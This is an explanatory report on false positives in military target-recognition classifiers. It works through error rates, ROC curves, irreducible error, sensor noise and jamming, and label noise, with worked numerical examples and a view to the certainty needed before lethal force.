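# False positives in military target classifiers: noisy data, jamming and the certainty needed for lethal force

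## What a target classifier does and how its errors are counted

A target classifier is software that assigns an object or person in sensor data to a class, such as military vehicle or civilian vehicle. Engineers have worked on the problem since the 1960s, mostly under the name automatic target recognition, according to Schachter's (2020) engineering textbook of that name. The software is attractive because sensors deliver more imagery than people can watch, and people get tired. This report is mainly concerned with one kind of error, the false positive, in which a classifier puts a civilian, or any other protected person or object, into a class that armed forces may attack. Causes can include wrong labels in the training data, a failing sensor, an opponent's jamming, or a civilian person or object that resembles a military one.

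A false positive causes harm only when a weapon, or a person with authority over one, acts on it. Anyone judging whether a classifier's output can support a decision to use force therefore needs to know how the classifier produces that output and what its published error rates measure.

### From the sensor to the decision

In an imaginary case, a drone with a thermal camera flies over a lorry on a road at night. The camera records heat as a grid of pixels, and the drone adds its position, the time and the range to the ground. An image gives only the angle that an object fills, so calculating the object's size also requires the range. If each pixel covers a ten-thousandth of a radian, a lorry 30 pixels long at 3,000 metres measures 30 × 0.0001 × 3,000 = 9 metres. If the range is wrong by a fifth, the calculated length is 7.2 or 10.8 metres.

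A detector then searches the whole image for anything that stands out from its surroundings and cuts out a small picture around it, called the region of interest. The classifier receives only these regions, so anything the detector misses is never classified. One of the simplest detectors in Schachter's tests subtracts the average brightness of the surroundings from the average brightness of a small window. This method finds hot vehicles on cool ground but misses cold vehicles on warm ground.

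The classifier reduces the region of interest to features, which are measured quantities such as length, edge patterns or the spread of heat. Engineers used to choose these by hand. In a convolutional neural network, now the most popular design, training sets them. Karlson, Ban and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input*. Layers of filters extract patterns from the image, and the network joins these into one long list of numbers, the feature vector. Its last layers turn the list into a box around the object, a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The researchers then used the boxes as aiming points for a simulated gun turret, which suggests how few steps there can be between labeling an object and aiming a weapon at it.

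Suppose the classifier labels the lorry "military vehicle, 0.83". That score is an 83% probability only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its confidence scores match observed frequencies. Checking this takes a separate test. Either way, the system compares the score with a threshold that somebody has chosen. If the threshold is 0.5, the lorry goes into the target report, with its location, class and score, and appears on a reviewer's screen.

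The reviewer often has poorer pictures than the software had. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of Schachter's textbook, gives the example of a recognizer that receives 14-bit pixels (16,384 shades of grey) at 120 frames a second, while the human watches 8-bit video (256 shades) at 30. So if a reviewer can't see why the software flagged the lorry, that doesn't show whether the software was right or wrong. But she may have information from outside the system, such as a radio report or knowledge of the road. The last step is the decision to attack, which belongs to a commander who has a legal duty to verify the target and must weigh things that aren't in a target report.

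### Who selects the target

Some chains have no reviewer. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The category includes weapons that a supervisor can override, as DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* adds that nobody outside the Pentagon knows exactly what "target groups" covers. Other systems only recommend targets to people.

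All of these can run the same classifier. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the American categories depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. The software's measured false positive rate is therefore the same in an autonomous weapon and in a system that recommends targets, but in the recommending system a person can reject a false positive before the weapon fires.

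When an operator orders a weapon to attack any tank in a valley, the operator chooses the class of target and the classifier picks the individual tanks. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, a draft by government experts meeting under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, states that a human setting the target's parameters does not by itself take a weapon out of the autonomous category. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained at the group's final session in 2026 that this holds where the system itself determines which objects within a given class to attack. On that reading, the classifier's output counts as the selection of the target.

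None of this wording is settled law. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the treaty's member states gave themselves two more years to work out an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding one. The American definitions may change too. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered the Pentagon's directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that.

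Both kinds of system are in use. In 2020 Schachter wrote that virtually all existing recognizers left decisions about weapons to humans. By November 2026 weapons with autonomous capabilities had raised concern in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and human oversight varied from one system to another, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relayed Reuters. The best-documented recommending system is the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to choose targets in the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications into ranked lists of targets, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Officers are supposed to review each entry, but the White House says US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about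 340 a day, which raises doubts about how long each review took.

### The class boundary

A classifier assigns an object to a class according to which side of a boundary its features fall on. With only two features, the boundary can be drawn on paper. If one axis is length in metres and the other is heat in degrees above the background, every vehicle is a point in this feature space. Training draws a line, the class boundary, that leaves most military examples on one side and most civilian examples on the other. A support vector machine, one of the older methods in Schachter's survey, places the line to leave the widest possible gap to the nearest training examples on each side. A neural network does something similar with a curved surface in a space of hundreds or thousands of features.

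Let the boundary in this toy version run where length plus half the heat equals 12, with anything above 12 counting as military.

| Vehicle | Length (m) | Heat (°C above background) | Length + ½ heat | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, engine running | 7 | 16 | 15 | military | correct |
| Family car | 4.5 | 6 | 7.5 | civilian | correct |
| Civilian lorry after a long drive | 9 | 10 | 14 | military | false positive |
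| Tank parked overnight | 7 | 2 | 8 | civilian | missed target |

The software classed the lorry from the road as military because long, hot objects fall on the military side of the line. It did not malfunction. Redrawing the line to put the lorry on the civilian side would put some tanks there too. If an army buys the same model of lorry, the military and civilian vehicles can fall on the same point, and then no line of any shape can separate them. The error that remains even for the best possible classifier is called the irreducible error.

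The confidence score usually grows with distance from the boundary. If *s* is the sum in the fourth column, a common formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8 × (s − 12)))

where the 0.8 sets how steeply the score rises. A point exactly on the line gets 0.5, the lorry gets 0.83 and the running tank 0.92. The formula contains no term for how many lorries there are in the district, or for whether anything like this lorry was in the training data.

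### Four outcomes and four rates

Suppose the drone examines 100 vehicles, 20 military and 80 civilian, with the threshold at 0.5. Each vehicle falls into one of four cells.

| | Classified as military | Classified as civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really military | 18 correct detections | 2 missed targets | 20 |
| Really civilian | 4 false positives | 76 correct rejections | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

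The base rate is the share of real targets among everything the system examines, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The detection rate is the share of real targets that the classifier flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that it flags, here 4 of 80, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged vehicles that are real targets, here 18 of 22, or 82%.

The 5% figure and the 18% of flagged vehicles that are civilian both come from the same four lorries, divided by different totals. Confusing the two percentages is probably the easiest mistake to make with these systems. An officer looking at a flagged vehicle needs to know the precision. A data sheet is more likely to give the detection rate and the false positive rate, because a laboratory can measure those without knowing how many real targets there will be where the system is used.

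Documents use different names for the same measure. The detection rate is also called "probability of detection" or "recall", and *Definitions and Performance Measures* calls precision "report reliability". Terms that look equivalent but aren't cause more trouble. A "false alarm rate" may count false alarms per square kilometre, per image or per hour, so a rock mistaken for a target in one second of video could count as 30 false alarms if each frame is counted separately, or as one. Karlson and colleagues also count a detection as a false positive when the software finds a real target but draws the box too far off, an error that doesn't involve mistaking a civilian for a target.

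The error rate also depends on what the testers decide to count. If a military truck is a target, a detection of the equivalent civilian truck could be counted as correct or as a false alarm, and the textbook chapter leaves that choice to each project. It also mentions a "don't care" class, whose members have no effect on the score. That is a reasonable convention for comparing two algorithms, but it could be disastrous for judging the danger to civilians, because the vehicles most likely to be fired on by mistake would drop out of the error rate. If the testers in the example had put the four lorries in "don't care", the false positive rate would have been zero.

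### Moving the threshold

The false positive rate also depends partly on the threshold chosen for labelling a vehicle as military. With a higher threshold, the classifier mislabels fewer civilian vehicles but misses more military ones.

| Threshold | Military vehicles flagged (of 20) | Civilian vehicles flagged (of 80) | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
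| 0.9 | 12 | 1 | 60% | 1.25% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 4 | 90% | 5% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 19 | 12 | 95% | 15% | 61% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier does not flag the lorry, which scored 0.83, but it also misses eight real military vehicles. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives what engineers call the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, a name that comes from its origin in the evaluation of radar in the 1950s. A perfect classifier's curve passes through the corner of the plot where detection is 100% and there are no false positives. If a classifier is useless, it flags civilian and military vehicles at equal rates whatever the threshold, and its curve is a diagonal line.

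A detection rate is meaningless on its own, because a classifier that flags everything reaches 100%. The usual remedy is to fix either the detection rate or the false positive rate and report the other. When Schachter screened several hundred detection algorithms on infrared images, one of his criteria was how much clutter (harmless objects that resemble targets) each algorithm flagged at the setting that caught 90% of the targets. This is a sensible way to rank algorithms, but it sets no limit on false positives. Somebody worried about civilians would instead fix the false positive rate and accept whatever detection rate results.

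People also summarize an ROC curve by the area under it, but curves of different shapes can have the same area. Where two curves cross, one classifier is better at low false positive rates and the other at high ones. For lethal force, only the low rates matter much. An ROC curve doesn't include the base rate, so it can't give the precision by itself.

### What the sensor cannot record

In law, whether a vehicle is military or civilian depends mostly on circumstances, although this section has so far treated it as a fixed property like length. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty with the main rules on targeting, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct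 part in hostilities. A soldier who surrenders gains protection while still wearing the same uniform.

A sensor records shape, heat, movement or radio emissions. A lorry carrying flour is a civilian object, but it may become a lawful target if it carries shells for a gun battery, even though its image would hardly change. Engineers use "target" even more loosely, and one textbook defines it as any object of military interest.

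A classifier therefore learns a stand-in for the legal category. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the sensor maker Hensoldt and the Fraunhofer research institute IOSB, outlines a ship classifier trained on types from a naval reference database and shows its results for a photograph of a whaling ship. The top score was 28% for "training ship", which the paper treats as a more or less civilian class, followed by 20% for "patrol boat". A map of the pixels that influenced the result highlighted the harpoon on the bow. The mechanism is clear, since a harpoon gun resembles other guns, but one hand-picked image can't show how often this happens. In the paper's imagined scenario, the software names no class and passes the case to an officer, who zooms in and recognises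 a fishing boat. Withholding a classification in this way is called abstention. It worked here because the two scores were low and close together, whereas a wrong class with a high score would have raised no warning.

The size of the gap depends on the class. A missile launcher is military by nature, so its shape is nearly enough to establish that it is a military target, unless it is a wreck or a museum piece. Shape is much weaker evidence for trucks, and weaker still for people. *Definitions and Performance Measures* cites an American programme called Dismount Identification Friend or Foe. In that programme, a person on foot counted as "identified" once the system had determined that he was carrying a large weapon and not timber or a farm tool, which may be useful to know but doesn't make him a foe.

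All of this is harder in contested conditions, where an opponent jams, deceives or hides from the sensors. Jamming buries a radar or radio signal in noise or adds false echoes, and decoys and camouflage netting have comparable effects on cameras. Schachter assumes that a military opponent is trying to defeat the classifier, whereas pedestrians rarely try to defeat a car's pedestrian detector. The opponent can also use civilian trucks, which moves the military class closer to the civilian one in feature space. The rates in the tables above describe one set of 100 vehicles under one set of conditions, and they apply on another day only to the extent that the day's data resemble the test data.

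## Judging whether the classes can be told apart

A classifier cannot tell an army's lorries from a haulage firm's if both use the same model of lorry. Suppose that of every 100 such lorries on a road, 70 belong to the firm and 30 to the army. A classifier would be most accurate if it labelled every lorry "civilian", and it would still be wrong about 30 in every 100.

Irreducible error extends this calculation to everything a sensor might record. Let *x* stand for the measured features of an object and η(*x*) for the probability that an object with those features is military. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, define the irreducible error, which they call the Bayes error, as the lowest error rate that any rule for assigning classes could reach. It equals

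irreducible error = average over all objects of min(η(*x*), 1 − η(*x*))

At each *x* the best rule picks the more probable class, so its chance of error is the probability of the other class. The lorries have η = 0.3 and contribute 0.3 to the average. An object with features that occur only on tanks contributes 0. The average error depends on the mix of objects in the area as well as on the sensor. It gives missed targets and false positives equal weight, but someone worried about civilians would give false positives more.

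### Why more data and larger models stop helping

A real classifier does somewhat worse than the best possible one because training puts the class boundary in slightly the wrong place. *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification* (Tumer and Ghosh, 1999) splits the total error into the irreducible error, which even the best possible classifier has, and an "added" error, which grows with the square of the distance between the actual boundary and the best one. More training examples move the boundary closer to the best one, and a larger model can produce boundary shapes that a small model can't, but both reduce only the added error.

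Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that, with enough correctly labelled examples, a learning algorithm will probably find a rule almost as good as the best one in the family it searches. A larger model widens the family, but no rule in any family can get below the irreducible error. *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) recounts Cover and Hart's 1967 result about the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. With unlimited data, this crude method makes at most twice the irreducible error, so even the most sophisticated network could do no better than halve its error.

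All of this assumes that the features stay the same. A network that reads raw pixels may well beat one that receives only length and heat, because the pixels contain more information. But that information is limited too. With equal numbers of military and civilian objects, a measurement must carry one bit of information about the class to classify every object correctly. *Information Theoretic Feature Transformation Learning for Brain Interfaces* (2019) sets out bounds on the lowest possible error, given the amount of information in the measurement. If the measurement carries 0.9 bits, the lowest possible error is at least 1.3%, by the two-class form of Fano's inequality, and at most 5%.

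Processing can preserve or lose that information, but it can't add any. If a lorry's number plate covers two pixels, software that enlarges the image will draw a plausible plate, but the digits will come from the software's training images. Enhancement may still help a particular classifier by making the existing information easier to use, which reduces the added error. For radar, *The Theoretical Limit of Radar Target Detection* (2021) derives a comparable ceiling for the simpler question of whether any target is present, and two standard detection methods stayed at or below it in the paper's simulations.

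### A worked example with one feature

Let a single feature follow a bell curve in each class. Civilian objects have a mean of 0 and military objects a mean of 4, and both have a standard deviation σ of 1. The classifier flags everything above a threshold *t*. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, then

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(*t* / σ)

detection rate = 1 − Φ((*t* − 4) / σ)

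A threshold of 3.09 gives a false positive rate of 1 − Φ(3.09) = 0.1% and a detection rate of 1 − Φ(−0.91) = 81.9%. If the sensor adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.73, the variances add up to 1 + 3 = 4, and the standard deviation doubles to 2.

| | Standard deviation | Threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sensor | 1 | 3.09 | 0.1% | 81.9% |
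| Noisy sensor, same threshold | 2 | 3.09 | 6.1% | 67.5% |
| Noisy sensor, threshold moved | 2 | 6.18 | 0.1% | 13.8% |

If the threshold stays the same, the classifier flags 61 of every 1,000 civilian objects instead of one. The share of real targets it detects falls much less, so a commander who watches only that figure might not notice a serious problem. Raising the threshold to 6.18 restores the 0.1% false positive rate, but the average military object scores only 4, so the system misses six of every seven targets.

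No rule based on this feature alone would do better than a simple threshold, because the odds that an object is military always rise with *x*. With equal numbers in each class, those odds are e^(4*x* − 8) for the clean sensor and e^(*x* − 2) for the noisy one. A reading of 3 therefore means a 98% probability that the object is military with the clean sensor, but 73% with the noisy one.

Putting the threshold halfway between the classes, at 2, gives the irreducible error, which is 2.3% with the clean sensor and 15.9% with the noisy one. If poor training had put the clean sensor's boundary at 2.5, the error would be 3.7%. More training data could remove the extra 1.4 percentage points but not the remaining 2.3. The spread added by real weather or jamming has to be measured, and the number of civilians among the flagged objects also depends on the base rate.

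### Choosing one warhead among other objects

In one published case from missile defence, the designers tried to work out the overlap in advance. After its burn, a ballistic missile travels as a cloud of objects, including the warhead, the empty booster, debris and the attitude control module, a unit that separates from the warhead after the burn. An interceptor can hit only one of them. *Parametric Classification Techniques for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense* (Silberman, 1998) describes a classifier for an infrared seeker, with an example from a US Navy study. The software reduces five seconds of readings (100 numbers) to the average brightness and the strength and main frequency of the flicker. The module is larger and therefore brighter, and it tumbles while the warhead spins steadily. Sensor noise distorted the signal from the dimmer warhead more, and it seemed to mask the slow main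 frequency in two of the five simulated warhead signals.

The classifier made no errors on that first data set, but five signals from each class are too few for that to mean much. To show how errors arise, Silberman then drew 6 warhead points and 10 module points from overlapping distributions. At the threshold where misses and false alarms were equally common, both rates were 33%. The interceptor's software compares the objects and picks the most warhead-like one instead of using a fixed threshold. With one warhead and one module, this method picked the wrong object in 15% of the possible pairings. The pairwise error rate is lower because a weak warhead reading causes no error if the module's reading is weaker still.

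Silberman measures separation with the "k-factor", the difference between the class means divided by the standard deviation. In the one-feature example, noise lowers the k-factor from 4 to 2, which raises the chance of picking the wrong one of two objects from 0.2% to 7.9%. With ten harmless objects beside the real target, the chance of picking a wrong one rises from 1.8% to 34%, because each extra object is another that could be mistaken for the target.

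Silberman's error curve levels off at 50% however many modules there are, because three of his six warhead points happened to lie beyond all ten module points. He grants that a larger sample might contain worse cases, but replies that the simulated points are all that anyone knows about the objects. His error figures are therefore exact for the simulation, but they don't cover a missile that behaves in some way the simulation left out. He also treats the objects as independent, although he acknowledges that the way the module releases the warhead affects the motion of both.

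The pairwise calculation is poorly suited to vehicles on a road because it relies on there being exactly one target, as there is exactly one warhead in the cloud. If a street has no military vehicles, the most military-looking vehicle is always a civilian one.

### What can separate the classes again

The simplest remedy for a noisy reading is to take several and average them. In the example, suppose the original standard deviation of 1 reflects real differences between vehicles and the sensor's noise accounts for any additional spread. Averaging reduces the noise but doesn't change the differences between vehicles. The table gives the detection rate when the threshold keeps the false positive rate at 0.1%. In the last column, half of the noise variance comes from a cause shared by all the readings, such as a calibration fault or haze over the road.

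| Number of looks | Detection rate, independent noise | Detection rate, half the noise in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| 4 | 47% | 23% |
| 16 | 72% | 27% |
| Unlimited | 81.9% | 29% |

If the noise is independent from one look to the next, enough looks can match the clean sensor's performance but not exceed it. If half the noise is common to every look, no number of looks is worth more than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the general problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, with upper limits on precision that "tend to be remarkably low". Thirty video frames from one second of flight are probably much closer to one look than to thirty.

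Looks become more independent when the viewpoint changes. *Pseudo-Zernike Based Multi-Pass Automatic Target Recognition From Multi-Channel SAR* (2014) used radar data from an aircraft that circled the scene at eight elevation angles, and each circle yielded 90 images of every vehicle. All nine vehicles were civilian (seven cars, a tractor and a forklift), so the data can show whether extra views help to tell vehicle types apart but can't give a false positive rate for military targets.

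Adding a different type of sensor can help more than taking extra looks, because it measures something else about the object. If four different features each have a k-factor of 2 and all their variation is independent, their combined k-factor is √(4 × 2²) = 4, and the detection rate returns to 81.9%, compared with 47% for four looks at the same feature. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fusion-Based Target Recognition Systems* reports a favourable case from synthetic data. Mid-wave infrared made up for the poor performance of visible and near-infrared cameras at night, and those cameras helped in the early morning, when targets blended into the background in mid-wave infrared. The fact sheet gives no error rates and describes the laboratory's own programme.

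Those two sensors complement each other because darkness and morning temperatures affect them differently. Smoke that blocks both would remove that advantage, as would a heated, tank-shaped decoy. Running several classifiers on the same image helps less. Tumer and Ghosh show that averaging *N* unbiased classifiers with uncorrelated errors divides the added error by *N* but leaves the irreducible error unchanged. Agreement between three networks given the same blurred image shouldn't count as three pieces of evidence.

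Context can reduce the variation within each class before the classes are compared. Silberman notes that if the viewing angle and the time left before impact are known, the interceptor can use a classifier built for those conditions, so the variation they cause no longer adds to the overlap. However, a specialised classifier works less well if the conditions turn out to be different. Behaviour over time can also help tell the classes apart. In the missile case it supplied two of the three features, since a single frame can't show flicker. For a vehicle on the ground, the equivalent might be its route, a stop at an ammunition store or its place in a column of rocket launchers.

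Context is dangerous when it comes from the same source as the suspicion. If a drone was sent to a road because of an informant's report, that report can't also confirm what the camera found there. Civilian behaviour also overlaps with military behaviour, just as shapes do. Lorries carrying food aid travel in columns too, sometimes at night.

In *Modeling confusion for autonomous systems*, Stover and Gibson (1992) used "confusion" for the state in which a system assigns similar confidence to "civilian" and "military" when classifying an aircraft. They argued that the system needs an explicit measure of this state so that it can choose between reacting and gathering more data. This is sensible, but waiting helps only if the next reading adds information that the earlier ones lacked.

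### Tanks, pickup trucks and people

Most of the overlap between tanks and civilian vehicles comes from the limits of the sensor. A tank's turret, gun and tracks together distinguish it from nearly every civilian vehicle. A tracked excavator may look like a tank at long range, but a closer pass provides enough pixels to tell them apart. Money spent on better cameras or a second sensor therefore addresses the main cause of the overlap.

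A farmer and an armed group may have bought the same model of pickup truck from the same dealer. The k-factor is then zero even with a perfect camera, and a classifier that detects 10% of the military trucks also flags 10% of the civilian ones. A mounted machine gun distinguishes some of the military trucks, unless the crew covers it with a tarpaulin. The only remaining differences are where the truck goes and what people do with it, and a classifier that receives single images has no information about either.

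People in uniform fall between the two. A helmet, a rifle and a pattern of clothing may be good evidence when the sensor is close enough to resolve them. Once a soldier surrenders, the relevant feature is the position of the hands, which may take up a few pixels or be hidden from a sensor overhead.

Where a person's status depends on conduct, the class depends on what the person is doing at that moment, and clothing or build may carry almost no information about it. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a mine or repairing a water pipe, with the same tool and the same movements. Ten more minutes of video will average out the noise in measurements of his posture but won't show what is in the hole. A ground patrol or a call to the water company could settle the question, because each draws on a source other than the camera. If no such source exists, the overlap between the classes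 is a property of the task, and a supplier can't fix it with a larger network, which can reduce only the error that comes from the model.

### Estimating the overlap

Nobody knows η(*x*) outside invented examples, so engineers have to estimate the irreducible error from data. Any classifier's true error rate is at least as high as the irreducible error, so a good result in a fair and sufficiently large test shows that the classes can be told apart at least that well under the test conditions. A bad result is more ambiguous, because the classifier may be at fault.

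Nearest-neighbour methods estimate a lower limit on the irreducible error. A nearest-neighbour classifier's error is at most twice the irreducible error, so a measured 10% suggests an irreducible error of at least 5%. The factor of two is guaranteed only with unlimited data. In *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025) tested such methods with realistic amounts of data. They generated artificial classes with a known overlap, ran more than 2,500 simulations for each set-up and compared several families of estimator. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate, but no estimator met all of the team's requirements.

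The team wanted 95% of the estimates to fall within a range less than 5 percentage points wide. Meeting that target for every shape of overlap they tried took 1,000 examples per class with two features, 2,000 with three and 2,500 with four. In the hardest arrangement, with twelve features and 500 examples per class, the best estimator's 95% range ran from about 11 points too low to 13 points too high. Engineers can compress a neural network's much longer list of features to a handful before estimating, but compression may discard the information that separated the classes.

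Even the 5-point target is a poor fit for weapons, because it is 50 times as wide as the 0.1% false positive rate in the example above and concerns total error rather than false positives. Estimates of this kind can indicate that two classes overlap heavily, but they can't establish that a very low false positive rate is achievable. Wheat and colleagues add that an estimate, or a classifier's test result, can fall below the true limit because the sample happens to be easy. Sensor drift also violates their methods' stated assumption that all the data follow one distribution.

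Another approach uses people's uncertainty instead of the features, so the number of features no longer matters. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) applies the formula for the irreducible error directly to "soft labels", which are probabilities in place of firm answers. If 35 of 50 analysts call a vehicle military, its soft label is 0.7 and it contributes 0.3 to the average. But the labels have to reflect the true probabilities, and Ushio and colleagues give an example where they didn't. People had labelled 10,000 small photographs, with about 50 answers to each, and the estimate for telling animals from other things was higher than the 0.05% test error of an existing network. The irreducible error can't exceed an error that some classifier has achieved. The estimate was too high because these people had seen shrunken photographs, whereas the original labels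 were based on the full-sized versions. Analysts who watch compressed video would introduce the same distortion into an estimate for a sensor that records more than their screens show.

Calibrating the soft labels doesn't necessarily fix this. If half the objects are military, a score of 0.5 for every object is perfectly calibrated, but it gives an error estimate of 50% even when the classes don't overlap. Ushio and colleagues prove that one method, isotonic calibration, converges on the right answer if the soft labels rank the objects correctly. They can't check the method's estimates directly on real data because the true value is unknown, so they use a test from *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021). The test deliberately corrupts a known share of the labels and checks whether the estimate rises by the right amount.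 This exposes estimators that respond badly to added noise, but it can't show how many labels were wrong to begin with.

The estimate of irreducible error is too low when too few analysts label each image. With only one analyst per image, every soft label is 0 or 1, and the formula gives an error of zero however much the classes overlap. It also gives zero for an image if fifty analysts all mistake the same civilian lorry for a military one, because it counts only their disagreement.

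## Checking the labels

If fifty analysts all mistake a civilian lorry for a military one, the lorry enters the training data as "military", and the classifier learns to treat similar vehicles as targets. Engineers call such errors label noise, whether they occur in the training data, the test data or a database that a targeting system relies on. Causes include human error, ambiguous images and faulty sensors. An opponent may also deliberately add false labels, which Diochnos treats separately as a poisoning attack.

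### How the errors are spread

The same number of wrong labels can be nearly harmless or very dangerous, depending on which objects are mislabelled. *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical prediction, describes the usual models of label noise. Under uniform noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong, as when a clerk's typing errors affect tanks and family cars equally. Under class-dependent noise, the chance depends on the object's true class. For example, analysts under orders to miss nothing will label many civilian vehicles military and few military vehicles civilian. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance also depends on the individual object, so a civilian lorry in a night-time column is more likely to be mislabelled than a hatchback outside a supermarket.

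The class-dependent case is simple enough to calculate. Let *r*0 be the share of civilian objects labelled military and *r*1 the share of military objects labelled civilian. As before, η(*x*) is the probability that an object with features *x* is military. Such an object can get the label "military" in two ways. It may be military and correctly labelled, with probability (1 − *r*1) × η(*x*), or civilian and wrongly labelled, with probability *r*0 × (1 − η(*x*)). Adding the two gives

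noisy probability = *r*0 + (1 − *r*0 − *r*1) × η(*x*)

A classifier trained on plenty of these labels learns the noisy probability instead of η(*x*). Suppose analysts label a fifth of civilian vehicles as military but never label a military vehicle as civilian, so *r*0 = 0.2 and *r*1 = 0. A car that is certainly not military then scores 0.2. A score of 0.5, the ordinary threshold, corresponds to a true probability of (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 37.5%, so the classifier flags some vehicles that are more likely to be civilian than military. The lorry that scored 0.83 in the first section would have a true probability of 79%, even if the score matched the noisy labels perfectly.

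| Threshold on the noisy score | True probability if *r*0 = 0.1, *r*1 = 0.1 | True probability if *r*0 = 0.2, *r*1 = 0 | True probability if *r*0 = 0, *r*1 = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.8 | 87.5% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 87.5% | no object scores this high |

Uniform label noise does not move the 0.5 threshold, but it pulls all the scores towards 0.5. Labelling military vehicles as civilian makes the classifier more cautious, so it misses more targets. The rate that endangers civilians is *r*0, the rate at which civilian vehicles are labelled as military.

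Poor labels raise the false positive rate more when the sensor is also poor, because the classes overlap more. In the one-feature example, with equal numbers in each class, the 37.5% cut-off moves the clean sensor's boundary from 2 to 1.87 and raises the false positive rate from 2.3% to 3.1%. With the noisy sensor, the boundary moves from 2 to 1.49 and the rate rises from 15.9% to 22.8%.

Instance-dependent noise can cause far more false positives with fewer wrong labels. On the road in the previous section, 70 of every 100 lorries of one model belonged to a haulage firm and 30 to the army. Suppose analysts label 40% of the firm's lorries military and label everything else correctly. The noisy probability for a lorry is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58, so the classifier flags every lorry of that model, and 70 of every 100 of those flags are false positives. If the firm's lorries are a tenth of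 the civilian vehicles in the data, the overall *r*0 is only 4%. If the same 4% were spread evenly over all civilian vehicles, the noisy probability for a lorry would be 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.3 = 0.33, and the classifier would flag none of them. A supplier's report that 96% of civilian labels are correct is consistent with either result.

### When correction works

If the user knows the two label-error rates and they depend only on class, the correction is easy. With *r*0 = 0.2 and *r*1 = 0, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 restores the 50% cut-off on the true probability. Engineers can also correct for them during training, by changing the penalty for a wrong answer so that its average over all possible label errors equals the penalty on clean labels.

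Uniform noise is easier still to handle. If a rule's true error rate is *e* and a share *r* of labels is wrong at random, the rule disagrees with the labels at a rate of *r* + (1 − 2*r*) × *e*. With *r* = 0.2, a rule with 5% true error disagrees with 23% of labels and a rule with 10% true error disagrees with 26%. The better rule still disagrees with fewer labels, so a learner can pick the rule that fits the noisy labels best, as Diochnos explains. But the gap has shrunk from five percentage points to three. Telling the two rules apart takes roughly 1 / (1 − 2*r*)² times as many examples, which is about 2.8 times as many here and 25 times as many if 40% of labels are wrong.

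Label error rates are harder to estimate than to use. For uniform random noise, Diochnos's chapter shows how to estimate an upper bound on the rate from a separate set of examples. The result assumes that some rule in the family being searched would make no errors on clean data, so any disagreement must come from the labels. That assumption often fails for military and civilian vehicles. In the one-feature example, the best rule disagrees with 15.9% of perfect labels when the sensor is noisy. It would disagree with the same share if the sensor were clean and about 14% of the labels were wrong. The first problem calls for a better sensor and the second for rechecking the labels, but the disagreement rate alone can't distinguish them. Readings far from the boundary can. With the noisy sensor and perfect labels, nearly all vehicles with very high readings are labeled "military", whereas random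 label errors would keep that share at about 86% however high the reading. This test works only if some readings occur almost exclusively in one class.

Where no such readings exist, *r*0 can be estimated from a group of vehicles known to be civilian. If annotators marked 20 of 100 municipal buses as military, *r*0 is about 0.2, at least for buses. When the noise varies from object to object, though, nobody can infer the rate for lorries from the rate for buses. A model of lorry labelled "military" 58% of the time could be 30% military with 40% of the civilian ones mislabelled, as above, or 58% military with every label correct. No statistical method can distinguish these cases from the labels and features alone. Somebody has to check a sample of lorries against a source that wasn't used for the original labelling, such as registration papers or a visit to the depot.

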